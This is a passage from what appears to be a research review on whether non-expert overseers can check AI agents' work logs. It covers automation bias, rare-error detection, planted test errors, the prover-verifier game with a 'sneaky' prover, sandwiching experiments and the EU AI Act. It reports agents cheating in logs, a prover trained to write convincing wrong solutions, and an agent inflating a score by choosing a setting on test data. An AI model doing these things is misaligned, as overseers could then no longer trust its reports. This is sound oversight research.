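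Missing steps were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six current models, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the texts. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since writers routinely skip steps that readers can fill in. The complaint-sorter agent's flaw can also be described as an omission. The agent never set aside a separate batch of complaints for choosing the setting, but its reasoning text contains no internal contradictions.

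Participants who missed an error responded as if the reasoning had none. They rated their agreement at 4.08 and their trust at 3.12, compared with 3.30 and 1.99 for those who reported the error. Missing the error did not necessarily cause the higher ratings, because people who already agreed with a verdict may have looked less hard for faults.

Tone also affected how often people reported errors. Park and colleagues reworded the reasoning with hedges such as "might" and "possibly", or with markers of certainty such as "definitely" and "it is evident that". Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged texts, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, while their trust hardly changed. These percentages appear to include texts without errors, so a confident tone may partly have made people less willing to report errors in general, whether or not the text contained one. But the drop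 was largest for missing steps, which people already found hardest to spot.

Moral questions are an unfavourable test, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody can look up the right answer. Every participant also saw some reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have judged the verdicts better or worse without it.

### Reasoning that crowds out what the reader knows

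In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) compared showing people an AI's reasoning with not showing it. They had 752 people act as hiring managers and predict whether a company would hire each of 40 candidates, based on ten past decisions. Participants made their own prediction first, then saw the AI's recommendation and could revise it. They earned money for every correct answer.

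For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI both had only ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted most in the formula that decided who was hired. The experimenters told them that the AI did not have this rating. The experimenters had designed the task so that the AI would predict better than people without the rating and worse than people with it.

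| | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, participant knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing more | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People who saw the reasoning deferred more to an AI that they knew was missing the most important fact, but the effect is modest, about four percentage points. Their accuracy improved less than the others', partly because seeing the reasoning had already made them slightly more accurate in the first half, when following the AI was usually wise. Their smaller gains therefore don't mean that they ended up with worse predictions.

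A lay overseer often has knowledge of this kind. The manager who ordered the complaint sorter may know that the company merged two departments last month, so the test complaints no longer resemble the ones coming in. The agent's reasoning will not mention the merger, and the more convincing that reasoning sounds, the less weight the manager may give to the merger. Committing to an initial prediction did not protect the participants in this experiment, so writing down such facts before opening the log may not protect the manager either.

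### Records of agents at work

A work log consists mainly of actions, so the closest experiments to reading one are the three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, carried out tasks in a web browser and displayed its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots. The tasks required patience but no specialist training.

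In the first study, participants supervised the agent themselves. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent failed to find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed. Many participants looked mainly at the final result and opened the record only if something in the result seemed unlikely.

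In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary, and could always open the full record. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants correctly assessed 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But the participants' explanations suggest that the type of summary also mattered. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little except the process.

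A lay reader is likely to make the same mistake with the complaint-sorter log. A summary of the log's main steps would make the mistake even more likely, because the summary would leave out which data the agent used for each step.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the full record and linked each item to the evidence for it. Each participant judged eight answers, half with the new display and half with the original.

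| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Half the answers were wrong, and the published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. They made slightly more correct judgments with the new display only because they rejected fewer right answers. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose by more than a point. The new display therefore helped participants catch errors faster, but not catch more of them, and left them less able to tell which of their judgments to doubt.

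One reason may be that the checklist showed a green tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, because the researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's own account. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as sums or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Each study had 12 participants, so all the figures are rough. The participants had some experience with agents and were working on everyday tasks, so a lay reader of a technical log would probably not do better.

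### Why explanations persuade

Some features of an explanation make it more satisfying without making it more correct. In a 2008 experiment, Weisberg, Keil and others gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, and bad ones only restated it. Half of each kind also included information about the brain that was irrelevant to the argument.

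According to *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, a review of later research, the irrelevant information made the bad explanations more satisfying but had no effect on the good ones. This pattern appeared in the first group, 81 novices, and in students taking an introductory neuroscience class, so a little training in the subject did not prevent it.

Follow-up work by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins ruled out the possibility that people were responding to extra length or jargon. In another of the group's experiments, described in *Idea Technology and Ideology*, people compared good and bad explanations directly. They usually picked the good one, but not when only the bad one mentioned the brain. Experts, by contrast, thought the irrelevant mention of the brain made the good explanations worse.

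A machine learning log contains much that could work in the same way. If the agent had written that setting 7 "uses a lower learning rate, which stabilises training", a lay reader might take this as the reason for the 74%. An expert would see at once that the sentence, even if true, has no bearing on whether the test score is trustworthy. Using plain language does not solve the problem, because experiments by Scharrer's team found that simple texts also make lay readers overconfident.

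The evidence on the length of explanations is mixed. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites studies in which people preferred longer explanations. In the hiring experiment, however, extensive reasoning persuaded participants no more than brief reasoning did, even though the extensive version contained three lines of argument and the brief one only the first. Seeing some reasoning mattered more in that experiment than how long it was, so shortening the reasoning would not have reduced deference.

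### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Explanations can help when they make verifying an answer easier than working it out. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, draw on two earlier works for this idea. Fok and Weld (2024), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. Vasconcelos and others (2023) found that people verify only when the effort is low enough.

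Suppose that one answer in ten is wrong and that acting on a wrong answer wastes five hours. Accepting every answer then wastes an average of 30 minutes per answer. Redoing a four-hour task would take much longer than that, so a sensible person without an explanation will accept the answer unchecked. If an explanation allows a ten-minute check that catches every error, checking saves an average of 20 minutes per answer. If the check takes 40 minutes, accepting the answer unchecked still takes less time on average, even though checking is six times faster than redoing the work.

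Expertise affects the benefit of checking. Suppose a lay person can also read the explanation in ten minutes but recognises only one error in five. The check then saves six minutes on average but takes ten. It is rational for this reader to defer to the AI, and a clearer display will change that only if it helps them recognise more errors or cuts the reading time to under six minutes.

Lim and colleagues tested people on problems that take little effort to check. They recruited 50 participants through announcements in university classes and gave them short problems in arithmetic, logic or factual reasoning. GPT-5 had written solutions of about four steps each, in six formats. Some solutions contained one planted error, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem, and participants had to say which step was wrong, if any.

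| Format | Errors located | False-alarm rate | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Ordered subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| The most common of several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

People found almost every error and raised few false alarms when they read plain reasoning. This is the strongest evidence that reasoning text aids oversight, and it shows that people do not simply accept whatever a model writes. But participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. They missed more than four errors in ten with the most popular format, a plan followed by a solution. They rated the ordered subproblems best for locating errors, but that format produced the most false alarms.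 Each participant saw each format only once in this part of the experiment, so small differences between formats mean little.

Several things could explain the contrast with the moral judgments. Readers can check a calculation on its own, but to notice a missing step they have to consider the whole argument, and Lim and colleagues planted no missing steps. Their texts were also very short. A real log can record hundreds of actions, and even a careful reader would struggle to give each one the attention these participants gave to four steps.

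An explanation in a work log should therefore help most with the checks that a lay person can already do. A link from the 74% in the report to the matching score in the output file would help the manager find that score, but it would not reveal the flaw in the method. A manager who didn't know the rule would have to check the method by testing the program again on new complaints. Labelling 500 of them by hand, at 30 seconds each, would take just over four hours, and a better explanation from the agent would not reduce that time.

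### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train models to produce solutions that are easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first presents evidence that ordinary training can make solutions harder to check. The researchers rewarded a model only for reaching the right answer to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on those from less heavily trained models.

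Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, then trained the prover in two roles. The prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. Training the next verifier on the sneaky solutions made it harder to fool, so the helpful prover had to write solutions that held up under closer checking.

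The verifier stood in for a person who knows less than the prover, and as the helpful solutions became easier for it to check, they also became easier for people. Over successive rounds, human judges became faster and more accurate on these solutions. They became less accurate on the sneaky ones, whose flaws went from obvious mistakes to small ones, such as translating words into the wrong equation. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the test with sneaky solutions was a pilot with design flaws. If the result holds, a model that learns to deceive a weak checker also learns to deceive people.

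The size of the gap between the models mattered too. The game worked when the verifier was roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by the computing power used to train them. When the verifier was one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the prover wrote poor, hard-to-read solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier that is too weak may be unable to check the work at all, however the prover presents it. A lay overseer may likewise be unable to check some technical research.

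Training the prover to be checkable also made it less accurate, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. The prover trained in the game solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only to be correct, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kim and Lee avoid the tax by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. In their experiment with small, older models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original game. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

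A translation of this kind does not record how the solver reached its answer. This doesn't matter for a mathematical proof, whose validity does not depend on how the model found it. But the overseer reading a work log needs to know what the agent did with the test data, and a polished account written afterwards could leave that out.

People may also be able to follow a text without being able to check it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that researchers use the word "legibility" for both. Kirchner and colleagues measured whether a weak checker can reject wrong solutions, while others measure whether a person can read and follow the text, often with an AI as the judge. By the second, easier standard, training a model only for correct answers seems to do little harm. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*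 (2026) found that such training lowered a model's legibility score by 2.1 points, to somewhat above 90. The complaint-sorter log would also score well by this standard because every sentence in it is clear, but a lay reader still can't use it to reject the 74% figure.

The prover-verifier game also depends on an answer key. The researchers knew the right answer to every mathematics problem, so they could reward the verifier for judging solutions correctly. Fuzzy research tasks have no such key. If developers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, they would again be training it to win approval, with a small model in place of the human reviewer.

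## Why do overseers stop checking, and what keeps them checking?

A lay overseer who knows how to compare a report with its output file may stop doing it after forty reports have matched their files, because opening the forty-first seems like a waste of time. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output and neglect other evidence. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation even though other evidence contradicts it.

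Both errors can happen with a work log. Suppose an AI monitor scans the complaint-sorter log and reports nothing. The manager makes an omission error by not opening the output file as a result. It is a commission error if the manager does open the file, notices that the twelve scores average less than the starting figure, and still follows the agent's recommendation to adopt setting 7.

### Students in a simulated cockpit

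*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one of the founding experiments. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six.

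| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3%. They also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by checking the gauges or the map. Excessive trust does not fully explain these errors, because on average the students underestimated the aid's reliability. Those who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility missed more events and followed more wrong instructions.

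The aid still improved the overall score. With it, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the twelve where it failed. At those rates, it would have had to fail on about a fifth of all events before the students did better without it. People can therefore score higher overall with automation even when they have largely stopped checking, although an overseer is there for the occasions when the system is wrong.

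In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka's group tried several simple remedies. Displaying "Verify" beside every instruction made no difference, and neither did telling students they must verify. Adding a second crew member to share the monitoring did not help either, though this person also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do. Explaining automation bias to the students reduced the wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 of six to 2.59, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Warning people about the bias may help them question a recommendation they can see, but nothing reminds them of the warning when the system raises no alarm.

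The participants were students who had seconds to respond and little at stake. An overseer reading a work log has more time and more reason to care, but also has far more to check than four gauges and usually has other work to do.

### Attention, workload and trust

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research of this kind in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and attributed both errors largely to attention. People monitor an automated system poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, because they turn to the tasks that will not get done without them. Monitoring also gets worse as trust grows. Someone who skips a check and sees no harm concludes that the check was unnecessary, then trusts the system more and checks less until they notice a failure.

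An overseer of research may never get that correction. If the manager approves the inflated 74%, nothing goes visibly wrong that day, and the approval feels like one more success. Parasuraman and Manzey also found these lapses in both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove them.

Later medical research shows how much expertise helps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, aided by suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

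| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong AI suggestions lowered accuracy by 37 percentage points among the most experienced readers and by 60 among the least experienced. Even the least experienced were radiologists, with some ability to judge the image themselves. A lay overseer facing a technical choice has less knowledge to check the AI's suggestion against. Another 2026 review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify.

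In a 2025 randomised trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

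Doctors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Only half the flawed set contained errors, so if the harm was confined to those patients, doctors scored about 28 points lower on each of them. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from losing correct advice rather than from following wrong advice. Still, the trial shows that flawed recommendations can mislead trained professionals even after a course longer than most overseers are likely to receive.

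### Why people miss rare errors

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. Psychologists study this with visual search, in which people look at a long series of images and say whether each contains a target. In a simulated baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

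People are also more likely to miss the kinds of targets that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a particular flaw in work logs, such as choosing a version by its test score, may turn up only once in several hundred logs, even if one log in twenty contains some flaw.

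Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to haste. People who seldom see a target get used to answering quickly, and often correct their mistakes if given the chance. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes misses mainly to drifting attention. Letting overseers withdraw an approval should help if haste is the main cause, but shorter sessions would be a better remedy for mind wandering.

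Finding a shape in an image takes seconds, and the searcher knows what the shape looks like. The results therefore apply better to checks that an overseer already knows how to do, such as counting the runs, than to flaws that the overseer would not recognise.

Such misses are more likely when the agent is usually right. In Anthropic's August study, 2.4% of the logs contained attempts to cheat. Someone who read five of those logs a week would see an attempt about once every eight weeks. In between, most of their objections would be mistaken, so they would learn to object less.

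The effect can be large even if their skill stays the same. The overseer who flags 60% of flawed logs and 30% of sound ones has a sensitivity (d′) of 0.78. If colleagues complain about the false alarms and the overseer becomes cautious enough to flag only 5% of sound logs, then at the same sensitivity the overseer will flag only about 19% of flawed ones.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users grow complacent. The reliable agent can still let fewer flawed logs through. If 50 of every 1,000 logs are flawed and the overseer catches 60% of them, 20 get through. If a better agent produces only 10 flawed logs and the overseer catches 20% of them, 8 get through. But the overseer now catches only 2 flawed logs per 1,000 instead of 30, so the company is relying on the agent and should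 not count the overseer as a second safeguard.

### Holding reviewers accountable

Telling people that they will answer for their mistakes is the simplest remedy, but the evidence is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check more. In a later laboratory experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reduced both kinds of error by holding participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

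Pilots in the simulator study also tended to "remember" seeing signals they would have expected but that were not there. An overseer's sincere statement that they checked the output file is therefore weak evidence that they did. A record of which files they opened would be better evidence, although a person can open a file without reading it.

An overseer who is blamed for approving flawed work, but not for rejecting sound work, has good reason to reject more of both. Accountability can also be unfair. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system failure they had no means to prevent. A lay overseer who signs off on a statistical method they don't understand is in that position. It would be fairer to hold them responsible for specific checks they can do, such as confirming that the reported figure matches the file.

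### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is to make people form their own view first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people who had to replace a high-carbohydrate ingredient in photographed meals. Some participants chose an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise it. Others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Together, these three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with immediately showing the suggestion with a simple explanation.

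Participants least liked the designs that most reduced over-reliance, so a company that chose tools by user satisfaction would probably drop them. These designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than people who don't.

Committing to an answer early does not remove deference either. In the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang, deference persisted even though every participant predicted first. Because no one skipped that step, the experiment can't show whether it reduced deference.

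A bigger obstacle for non-experts is that early commitment works only if their own view is informed. Most adults know roughly which foods are high in carbohydrate, but a manager asked to estimate a complaint sorter's accuracy before reading the report would be guessing, and would have little reason to stick to the guess if the report gave a different figure. The manager could instead commit to a procedure, for instance by writing down a plan to count the runs, find the reported figure in the output file and ask which data the agent used to choose the final version. Someone with training would have to suggest that last question. Experts mainly need more time, because they have to read the log before its summary to form an independent view.

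### Inserting known errors

Airports test baggage screeners with a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. A screener who spots the fake threat learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

Until recently, it was unclear whether tests like these also help people find real targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and others tried seven ways to keep people from missing rare targets, and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, though these bursts also increased false alarms.

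In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) spread the test images throughout the work instead. In one experiment, 32 students looked for a T or an O among similar shapes, and each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary images. The researchers then mixed 50 test images into 150 ordinary ones. Each test image contained a target, and a red circle showed where it was after the student answered. Detection in the ordinary images rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms.

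Eye tracking suggested why. The students looked sooner at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the tests, but they did not inspect more shapes before giving up. In another experiment, when all the test images contained the same letter, detection of the other letter did not improve.

This suggests that overseers of work logs get better at finding the kinds of error planted in them. Planting wrong figures would keep a lay overseer alert to wrong figures, but would probably not help them notice a version chosen by its test score. An expert could plant that flaw too, and explaining it afterwards might teach the overseer to recognise it.

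Planted errors are also the only remedy that measures how attentive an overseer is, but measuring this precisely takes many planted errors. If an overseer finds 12 of 20, the true hit rate is probably between 36% and 81%. Finding 60 of 100 narrows the range to about 50–70%. Annotators for *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* needed 1.25 to 2.5 hours per log, so reading 100 test logs at that pace would take 125 to 250 hours.

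Somebody also has to write realistic errors and make sure that nobody bases a decision on a doctored log. Language models can do some of the writing, as they did for Queen's team, but people still have to remove errors that are too easy, or the measured hit rate will be too high. Planting errors may not be the best use of that time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people read each scan.

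### Watching agents in a biology laboratory

These experiments gave people a defined task with a known right answer. Passi and Singh spent time in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary laboratory tasks. They describe three kinds of oversight: auditing a run after it ends, monitoring it live, and steering the agent before it starts.

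#### Auditing afterwards

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory's rule is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's answer fell within the permitted margin and would have passed.

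The team found the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had reached its answer. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong." A lay overseer who only compared the answer with the expected one would have approved it. With the laboratory's written rule and some ability to read code, that overseer could have seen that the script used only one fly.

Auditing also takes time out of proportion to the task. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

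#### Monitoring live

Another task was to label whether a fly's leg was in the air or on the ground at each moment. The lead researcher checked these labels with a plot of the two front legs. The front legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Anyone could learn to read that plot in a minute, so it is a good example of expertise that an expert can teach a non-expert.

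The same task also shows that such a plot may not reveal every error. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between them and doesn't adjust for this will attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible, so an overseer who had learned only to look for alternating lines would feel reassured.

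Passi and Singh want live displays to show a few signals like these instead of everything the agent does. The laboratory provides only indirect evidence for this, because its scientists examined finished runs and did not watch the agents continuously. Live monitoring also adds time pressure, since the overseer has to understand a step before the agent builds on it.

#### Steering

The scientists also debated how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. A minimal prompt stated the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. The project's supervisor worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent would get credit for the scientists' reasoning.

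That worry matters less outside a test, where users want the agent to succeed. But non-experts can't write the maximal prompt, because they may not know that even a simple instruction like "Calculate an average for each fly first" is needed. A laboratory or company could have experts write standard instructions for common tasks, which non-experts could reuse and check against the log.

Passi and Singh conclude that overseers can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the agent, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. In the systems they observed, builders mostly gave overseers ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval requests, and less help with understanding when to use them. Their cases come from one laboratory of specialists and include no error rates, so they illustrate how oversight fails but not how often.

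### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

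Skitka's results suggest that awareness alone helps only modestly, since explaining the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The Act requires more than awareness for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. In most uses, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation may work better than the shared monitoring that failed in Skitka's experiment.

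Most automated researchers fall outside these rules. A system counts as high-risk if it has a listed use in an area such as hiring, education, credit or policing, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Research is not a listed use. The Act also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research and development, and research on AI systems before they reach the market. A company may therefore let an untrained manager approve an agent's research without breaching either article.

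The law could still affect the research indirectly. If an agent improved a program that ranks job applicants, that program would normally count as high-risk, and its provider would have to state its accuracy in the instructions for use. If that figure were inflated in the same way as the complaint sorter's 74%, the provider would have a legal problem, no matter who had approved the work log.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

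## What have sandwiching experiments shown?

An attentive overseer may still lack the knowledge to recognise a flaw. Researchers have therefore tested whether people can get that knowledge from the AI system they are supervising, even though they are supposed to be checking its answers. Many of these tests draw on a design called sandwiching, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. In this design, non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts who know more than the model grade the result.

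### Cotra's proposal

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the three roles in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The model has most of the knowledge a task requires but does not use it reliably. The non-experts understand the task but could not do it well alone or tell whether the model has done it well. They may question the model, retrain it or use other tools, but they get no help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. When the non-experts are convinced that the model performs reliably, the experts check whether they are right.

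Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any doctor could read, along with outdated studies and uninformed posts on social media. The non-experts could not ask a doctor or open a medical textbook, and they would have to get the model to give only sound advice. They might accept only advice that the model repeats consistently and backs with reasonable evidence. Doctors would then judge the advice.

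The experts take no part until the end because the experiment simulates a time when no expert knows more than the model. If non-experts can repeatedly get reliable work out of a model while experts can catch their mistakes, there is some reason to trust the same method when nobody can. A manager reading an automated researcher's log is already in the non-expert's position, usually without an expert to grade the outcome.

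### Exam questions and short stories

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran a small first test with two simplifications. Participants could only chat with the model, and answer keys replaced experts.

They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, each with four options. MMLU is mostly made up of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of which require specialised knowledge. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes per question, so they needed the model to find the relevant passages.

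A data-labelling company supplied five participants for each set. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without it, and could not search the web. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who had scored far above the others without help, because sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model. They acknowledge that the exclusion makes it harder to observe cases where the model's help is useless.

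| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Story questions (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about ten points higher than the model at its best, and beat their own unaided scores by even more. They reported several useful habits. On exam questions, they asked for facts and definitions before an answer, so that a wrong answer would not sway them. They also posed each option as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation, to see whether the model's answers conflicted. On story questions, they asked for a quotation and looked it up in the text.

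The model's help raised participants' confidence as well as their accuracy. On exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, and participants went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. The group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims and did not consider the method good enough for high-stakes use.

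### Answering what they knew and deferring on the rest

With a model's help, people can score higher than both the model alone and their own unaided attempts without detecting any errors in arguments they don't understand. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Confirmation bias* that participants may have answered the exam questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others.

Suppose someone knows 40% of the answers, knows which ones those are, and otherwise follows a model that is right 75% of the time. They will score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 85%, ten points more than the model. But they accept all of the model's mistakes on the questions they could not answer. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions as the model improves.

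| Model's accuracy | Model's errors | Errors the person corrects | Errors that remain | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 250 | 100 | 150 | 85.0% |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 60 | 94.0% |
| 98% | 20 | 8 | 12 | 98.8% |

With a model that is right 98% of the time, the person adds less than one percentage point. Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes that the model's errors are spread evenly across questions. A better model will probably stop making mistakes on the questions lay people can answer before it gets the rest right.

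This person catches wrong answers only on questions they could have answered without the model. They would also look like a good overseer by the usual measures, because they flag 40% of the wrong answers and none of the right ones.

The same calculation comes close to the results that Bowman and colleagues reported. If unaided participants knew some answers and guessed the others among four options, their score of 57.2% means that they knew about 43%. They would have scored 75.6% if they had deferred on the remaining 57% to a model that was right 57.2% of the time, and they actually scored 75.4%. For the stories, the calculation gives 72.0%, and participants scored 76.8%. If participants got as much out of the model as the best prompting method did, the calculation gives 80% and 77%, respectively.

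These estimates are rough because the model may have been less accurate on the questions that people found hard, and each score is based on only 100 questions. They show that participants could have made these gains without catching any errors they lacked the knowledge to see, though they don't prove that participants deferred to the model.

Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of deference in the original conversations. On exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. This pattern is only weak evidence that cross-examining the model fails to expose its mistakes, because people also ask more about questions they find difficult, and would get more of those wrong whatever method they used.

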